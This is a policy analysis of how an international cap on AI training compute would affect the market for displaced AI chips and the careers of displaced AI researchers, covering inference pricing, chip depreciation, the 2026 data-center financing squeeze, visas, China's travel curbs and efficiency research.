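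The controls do have one advantage over China's mining ban, because very few factories make advanced AI chips. Barnett considers new production much easier to track than chips already sold. If a cap began with good records of new chips, untracked chips would become less of a problem as they aged and their owners struggled to replace them.

### How much inference would the market have to absorb?

AI companies rarely disclose how they divide their compute. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with about $5 billion going to research and development and $2 billion to inference. Most of the research compute went to experiments and other development work rather than the final training runs of released models. The hypothetical company in Larsen and Dean's proposal divides its compute similarly.

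A ban on large training runs alone might therefore free fewer chips than it first appears, because many experiments are small enough to remain legal. A full pause on research would free far more. If a company with OpenAI's 2024 budget moved everything to inference, it would have 3.5 times as much to sell. What happened to its revenue would depend on how strongly customers responded to lower prices, which economists call the elasticity of demand. If the elasticity is constant,

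new price ÷ old price = 3.5^(−1/elasticity)

| Extra use when the price falls by 1% | New price, compared with the old | New revenue, compared with the old |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8% | 29% |
| 1% | 29% | 100% |
| 2% | 53% | 187% |

The three elasticities are only illustrations, and the increase for the whole industry would be smaller than 3.5 times because many cloud companies' chips already do inference. But two people who agree on the number of displaced chips can still disagree about whether a cap would ruin the chips' owners if they assume different elasticities.

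MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, are fairly optimistic about inference. They argue that existing models are good enough for almost all normal business uses, and that developers should spend less on training and more on serving customers. As evidence, they say that spending on Fable 5, Anthropic's most expensive model, has plateaued at about 11 percent of revenue from the company's tools. But high prices could also explain the plateau, and they admit that a strategy built on inference might fail. Many businesses are already limiting their employees' use of AI or switching to cheaper models.

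### Low precision and scientific computing

Inference suits AI chips because neural networks tolerate rounding. Storing a weight of 0.7312 as 0.73 usually changes a model's answer very little. Shorter numbers also take up less memory, which speeds up inference because a chip running a model often spends more time fetching weights from memory than doing arithmetic. Nvidia has therefore devoted more and more of its chips to eight-bit or even four-bit calculations.

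Many scientific simulations need 64-bit numbers. A simulation of air flowing around a wing may repeat its calculations millions of times, using each result in the next step, so small rounding errors can grow until they spoil the answer. By Nvidia's specifications, the H100 performs up to 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second. The B300, released in 2025, is much faster for AI but performs only about 1.3 trillion. If a cap forced owners to find other uses for their chips, the older H100 might therefore suit a physics laboratory better than the B300.

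Software can partly make up for this by emulating high precision, which means combining many low-precision multiplications into one high-precision one. For example, to calculate 1,234 × 5,678 on a device that can multiply only two-digit numbers, one can split the first number into 12 and 34 and the second into 56 and 78, multiply each part of one by each part of the other, and add the four products, each followed by the right number of zeros. Emulation splits a 64-bit number in a similar way, but into more pieces.

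Emulation saves time if the rough arithmetic is fast enough. Suppose a chip does rough arithmetic 3,000 times as fast as 64-bit arithmetic, and each 64-bit multiplication takes 100 rough ones. Emulation is then about 30 times as fast as the chip's own 64-bit units. It works best for programs that mostly multiply large tables of numbers. Many weather and fluid simulations would gain little because they spend their time moving data.

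Even with perfect emulation, there would be too few scientific customers for the displaced chips. El Capitan, the supercomputer that Lawrence Livermore uses to simulate nuclear weapons, has about 44,000 accelerator chips, less than half the number in a 100,000-chip AI data center. Universities and laboratories would welcome cheap chips, but they would also need money for electricity and for programmers to adapt their software. Science could make good use of some of the chips, but inference would still be the only market large enough for most of them.

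### What an old chip is worth

In their accounts, companies assume that AI hardware lasts about five or six years. In 2025 Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five because AI technology was changing quickly. These are estimates of how long equipment is worth running, and a chip may keep working for longer.

Rental prices for chips can fall much faster than the chips wear out. The entrepreneur Eugene Cheah reported in *$2 H100s* (2024) that renting an H100 cost about $8 an hour in 2023 and about $2 a year later. The chips still worked as well as before, but cloud companies had many more of them to rent.

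An owner may keep running a chip even after its rent collapses. Suppose an H100, with its share of the server and cooling, uses 1.4 kilowatts and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A rent of 20 cents an hour would cover the 14 cents of electricity and leave a little for staff and repairs. But at 80 percent use, that rent would bring in only about $1,400 a year. If the owner had borrowed $31,000 at 16 percent to buy the chip, the interest alone would be about $5,000 a year. Very low rents would therefore probably bankrupt the owner, and someone else would take over the chip and keep running it.

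A cap could also slow the chips' loss of value. Old chips become unattractive mainly because newer ones do the same work with less electricity, and the draft treaty's limits on chip research and production would reduce competition from new models. Whether this effect would outweigh the glut of inference would depend on how strict the two limits were.

### The financing squeeze of fall 2026

In October 2026 investors began to doubt that AI data centers would earn enough to repay their owners' debts. Attention centered on CoreWeave, a neocloud (a newer cloud company that specializes in renting out AI chips). It had about $50 billion in debt and nearly $13 billion in expected revenue for the year, according to BNN Bloomberg's *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026). EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026) puts its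 debt at $35.6 billion at the end of June. Later borrowing or a broader definition of debt could explain the difference.

Bonds that CoreWeave had issued in June at 9.675 percent were yielding about 15 percent by mid-October, and another issue yielded more than 16 percent. If the company had to refinance all $50 billion at 16 percent, it would owe $8 billion a year in interest, more than half of its expected revenue. The price of default insurance implied a nearly 63 percent chance of default within five years. That probably overstates the danger, because the sellers also charge for taking the risk.

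AI was not the only cause. Phillips and Peck (2026), in *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*, note that high inflation figures had just pushed up interest rates on government debt, which tends to hurt company bonds. But a forecast by the research firm Gartner, cited by MacCarthy and Klaus, gave investors a more specific reason to worry, with spending on AI infrastructure through 2030 at $7 trillion and related revenue at $3.6 trillion. A stock market crash in early November erased about $3 trillion, though CoreWeave's shares recovered somewhat the following week.

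Developers also canceled or lost many projects. Christian (2026), in *There Are Signs of Serious Trouble in the Data Center Industry*, reports that 47 large American projects had fallen through in 2026 and that Bernstein analysts considered only about 35 percent of planned facilities feasible. 정 (2026), in *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓*, more carefully describes the same count as at least 47 projects that developers had delayed or withdrawn or that had failed to win approval, so some may still go ahead.

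*Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) separately counts 16 projects, worth an estimated $64 billion, that were stopped after local opposition in the third quarter, compared with seven a year earlier. Of the 16, local governments formally rejected seven and blocked four through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. These cancellations are better evidence about towns' resistance to data centers than about demand for AI.

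The squeeze is therefore a poor test of what happens when chips lose their use. BNN Bloomberg still described demand for computing as soaring and Nvidia's processors as in tight supply, and a project canceled at the planning stage leaves no chips to convert. The squeeze is more informative about the industry's finances. It suggests that a cap could bankrupt some owners within months, before they could find new customers. Some executives already expect the number of neoclouds to fall from several hundred to between seven and ten.

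Advance notice of a cap would let developers cancel projects before buying the chips, which is much cheaper than converting the chips afterwards. But it would give lenders time to withdraw and governments time to stockpile chips. A loan guarantee announced with the cap might keep useful inference companies in business, though taxpayers would bear some of the cost of earlier speculation.

### Why a slump is different from a cap

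In an ordinary slump, low prices bring buyers back. If chip rents halved, a developer with enough cash could train a frontier model for much less, so a slump in the AI industry might speed up some of the work that a cap is meant to stop. A cap would outlaw that training, so rents would have to fall until permitted uses absorbed the chips, and they could stay low for as long as the cap lasted.

Ethereum miners had no reason to hide their cards after the Merge, because the cards no longer earned anything, while Chinese Bitcoin miners could still earn money after China's ban and kept mining in secret. Chip owners under a cap would be more like the Bitcoin miners, because a frontier developer might offer $5 an hour for a chip that earns 50 cents from legal inference.

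Bankruptcy also needs different rules, because the highest bidder for a failed company's chips might intend to violate the cap. In an ordinary slump, creditors can sell the chips to whoever offers the most, and the economy usually benefits when they return to use. Under a cap, the government would need the right to approve each sale, and probably money to buy chips that no acceptable customer wanted. It would also have to keep inspectors and guards at the company's data centers while the courts decided who owned the equipment.

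## Where AI researchers might go

A government can guard a bankrupt data center, but the engineers who worked there will look for other jobs. Few would be as poor as the Soviet weapons scientists of 1992. Their choices would depend more on pay, interest in the work and immigration law.

### How many people matter

Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They added up the contributors that six developers each listed for a major model, from 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5 to 168 for the Chinese model Kimi K2, and got 2,708. They nearly doubled this total because companies such as Anthropic and xAI do not publish comparable lists. The estimate is very rough, since a listed contributor may have spent only a few weeks on a model and the companies have kept hiring.

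Scher and colleagues think a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to frontier development. Their main evidence is a 2025 interview in which David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, guessed that fewer than 150 people could be trusted with a giant compute budget to develop a frontier model. At the other extreme, Scher and colleagues put attendance at top AI conferences at about 70,000, but they give no source, and conferences also attract students and recruiters.

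Which of these groups matters depends on what a cap has to prevent. Perhaps only a few hundred people know how to plan a very large training run and fix it when it goes wrong. But almost any of the 70,000 might find a training method that needs less compute, since that may take only one good idea and a small cluster.

Supporting the smaller groups would be affordable. Paying 5,000 people $1 million each would cost $5 billion a year, about what American planners expected to spend annually on maintaining nuclear weapons without testing them.

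### Pay, visas and travel limits

For some researchers, $1 million would be a large pay cut. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Altman had a reason to exaggerate the offers, but Meta did hire several OpenAI researchers that summer. These cases are weak evidence about the pay or job changes of ordinary engineers.

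*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* cites an estimate that about two thirds of top AI talent in the United States was educated abroad, mostly in China and India. Some have since become citizens or permanent residents, but someone on an employer-sponsored visa such as the H-1B has 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing a job. If a cap caused layoffs at every AI company at once, researchers on these visas could have to leave the country within about two months.

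Congress could prevent that cheaply by letting displaced researchers stay without a sponsor. It did something similar in 1992, when it offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet scientists with expertise in weapons and other high-technology fields.

China already restricts travel by some of its AI researchers. ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026), a Bloomberg report from May, says that some founders, researchers and executives at private companies now need official approval to go abroad. Officials choose them for their importance to the country as well as their rank or employer. Some top engineers must also hand their passports to their employers, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. In September the authorities extended the approval requirement to the spouses and children of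 some AI and chip executives, according to 黃's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026).

All three accounts rely on Bloomberg's unnamed sources, so they don't confirm one another. It is unclear how many people the limits cover. China's new exit rules, which are public and have been in force since September 15, allow exit bans on people who endanger "industrial or technological security", according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

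China wants its most important AI researchers to keep working on advanced AI, but a cap would try to stop them. A list of these researchers could help China enforce a treaty, but also staff a secret project. American inspectors would have to interview people whom China regards as strategic assets. Limits on these researchers could also backfire, because ambitious engineers may leave China earlier in their careers, before officials consider them important.

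### Jobs that a cap would leave open

Many displaced researchers could probably stay with their employers and work on products or on making inference cheaper. Software companies often reorganize, and the people who run servers or clean data can do much the same work whatever the model is for. The researchers who design new models would have to change their work more.

Safety research would use many of AI researchers' skills but, as at the nuclear weapons laboratories, it could also preserve the skills that the cap is meant to restrict. Applied science, such as drug discovery or climate modeling, is further from frontier training, so researchers would have to learn a new subject or join a team that already knows it. They would probably also take a larger pay cut than in safety research.

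Government could use some AI researchers as inspectors, but it hires slowly. LawAI, an AI law research institute, examined how US agencies could bring in outside AI experts during a crisis. Even the faster hiring routes usually take three to six months. A top-level security clearance can take more than a year, and only citizens can get one. Conflict-of-interest rules are another obstacle for people who own shares in AI companies.

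LawAI proposes a national reserve corps of experts whom the government would vet in advance and call up when needed. A government planning a cap could use such a corps to recruit inspectors before the cap took effect. People who have trained frontier models would be good at guessing how a company might hide a training run.

Universities offer more freedom but much less pay and compute. A sudden influx of AI researchers could also crowd out the academics already there, as Soviet mathematicians did in some fields of American mathematics.

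Some researchers might move to a country outside the cap. Chips might be scarce there, but researchers don't have to live near the chips they use. The draft treaty's commentary considers a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Police stopped North Korea's recruits at a Moscow airport, but they couldn't stop remote workers that way, because remote workers don't need to travel.

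### Getting more from less compute

The most worrying destination is research that makes training more efficient. A researcher can do it without leaving home or owning a large cluster, and every success lets other people do more with the compute the cap still allows.

Suppose a model now takes 10^26 FLOP to train, and the compute needed keeps falling at a rate within Barnett's range of 3 to 60 times a year. The time until an equally capable model fits under a lower limit is

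years = log(reduction needed) ÷ log(yearly gain)

| Yearly efficiency gain | Until 10^24 FLOP is enough | Until 10^22 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 10 times | 2.0 years | 4.0 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

The two limits are the draft treaty's ceiling and the level at which its monitoring starts. At the fastest rate, after a little over two years someone could therefore use sixteen chips to train a model that a cap was meant to prevent, without needing anyone's permission. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

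These rates come from a period when AI companies were rapidly adding chips and staff. Researchers find better methods partly by running experiments, so a cap would slow their progress. The AI Futures Project's forecasting model roughly estimates the slowdown. In a run from early 2026, AI fully automates coding in 2030 if compute keeps growing, but in 2039 if growth in compute for experiments and training stops at the start of 2027. Overall progress is then about four times slower.

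The result depends on how much researchers need compute. The model assumes that ten times as much compute for experiments produces about 2.5 times as much research effort, while having a hundred times as many people write code only doubles it. Compute for experiments has also been growing faster than the workforce, so, by a simplified calculation, it accounts for roughly 70 percent of the growth in research effort.

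The delay comes partly from slower efficiency research, which the same calculation suggests would run at about half its usual speed, and partly from the lack of additional compute for training. Half speed would double the times in the table, which would help a government a lot but would not make a fixed compute limit safe indefinitely.

In the model, stopping compute growth later achieves much less. A stop at the start of 2029 delays automated coding by only about a year, because companies have accumulated so many chips by then. Amodei says AI progress has sped up since that model run, so a cap imposed in 2027 may have less effect than the 2039 date suggests.

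The run also leaves out some effects of an actual cap. It holds compute constant, whereas a full pause would take away most of the compute now used for experiments. If the model's assumption also holds in reverse, cutting that compute to a tenth would reduce research effort by 60 percent. But an unexpected discovery could reduce the need for compute much faster than the average rate, or come from a kind of AI that needs far fewer chips.

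Inspectors might catch banned research, because an unfamiliar method in a training run they reviewed would be evidence that someone had broken the rules. To detect training spread over many small sites, Barnett suggests asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, though a skilled developer might disguise the transfers. Neither measure would catch someone who tests an idea on a small model and sends the results to a friend.

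### Getting staff to accept a pause

AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, which would lose much of their value if the companies had to stop improving their models. Suppose a researcher earns $500,000 in salary and $1.5 million in shares each year. If the shares lost 80 percent of their value, total pay would fall from $2 million to $800,000. The researcher would still have a very high income, but also a strong reason to oppose the pause.

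Staff can also put pressure on their employer. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, nearly all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within days. A company considering a pause on its own might fear losing its best people to a competitor, where they would continue the same work. A cap on all companies would remove most of that threat, but employees would still lose money and might lobby against the cap.

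Companies could make a pause easier to accept by paying more in cash or buying back shares beforehand. They could also warn staff early, agree with each person on a project they would join if a pause began, or offer several years of paid leave. An early version of Anthropic's safety policy committed the company to manage its finances so that it could support a pause.

A company could warn researchers of a pause without giving the date, and so still close off its code and model weights before announcing that the pause had begun. Paid leave would reduce resentment and give people less reason to go abroad. It would not stop them from doing efficiency research at home unless the terms forbade it, and those terms would be hard to enforce.

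Researchers could also start a pause themselves. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a conditional pledge, in which each signatory promises to stop improving AI models for a set number of months if enough people at every frontier lab sign too. A website would publish the number of signatures from each lab but keep the names secret until the condition was met. Researchers would therefore have to risk their jobs only once they knew that many others would do the same.

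The pledge is only a proposal, and it has practical problems. The organizers would have to verify where people work without alerting their employers, and Chinese researchers might risk more than their jobs. If one lab near the frontier refused, it could soon overtake the others. More than a thousand employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, but walking out would be a much greater sacrifice than signing a letter.

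### The objection from scientific freedom

Researchers could reasonably fear that a government would use the draft treaty's interviews, job monitoring and publication bans against its critics. They might also avoid permitted topics close to forbidden ones. China's exit rules show the danger of vague wording. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that the authorities can easily adjust what counts as a security offense.

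Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they consider it necessary here because better algorithms would undermine a limit on compute alone. They propose narrow rules, shared control by several countries, and transparency. They think a race to superintelligence threatens freedom more than these restrictions would, because it might leave one to ten people in control of the world's most powerful technology.

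The United States has long restricted nuclear research and can order inventors to keep some patent applications secret. But courts have not settled whether the nuclear rules are compatible with free speech, because the government dropped its best-known case in 1979. Many nuclear weapons scientists accepted secrecy as a condition of their jobs, while AI researchers who joined a university or a private company may not have expected it.

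The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* recommends that Western countries retain AI talent through better funding, a sense of civic purpose and careful security safeguards, without copying China's coercive controls. That could reduce emigration, much as small grants helped keep Soviet scientists in research. But a well-funded researcher who stays could still publish a method that undermines a cap.

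Leaving researchers alone could also lead to more surveillance later. If algorithms kept improving, a government that wanted to maintain the cap would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong and perhaps impossible. Interviewing several thousand specialists would intrude on far fewer people. This is a good argument for restricting research if the cap is meant to last many years, but during a pause of a few months the restrictions would probably do more harm than good.

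### When AI does the research

Unlike a weapons laboratory, which could not copy its best designer, an AI company can run thousands of copies of its best model. Limits on human researchers will therefore become less effective as models do more of the research.

How quickly redeploying researchers becomes less effective at slowing AI progress depends on whether models can replace them or only help them. Suppose models do four fifths of the work on a new training method, and people do the rest by deciding which ideas deserve a large experiment. Keeping those people away would stop most progress if the models chose badly, but would hardly slow the project if the models chose almost as well. In the second case, a walkout by researchers would also have less effect, so a conditional pledge to walk out might achieve more now than in a few years.

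Most plans for a cap would keep existing models available to customers, so displaced researchers could use them too. A weapons designer who lost a job also lost a laboratory and colleagues, but an AI researcher on paid leave could have several AI agents search for better training methods and test them on a few chips. To prevent that, a government would have to monitor what customers ask the models to do, including customers who have never worked for an AI company.
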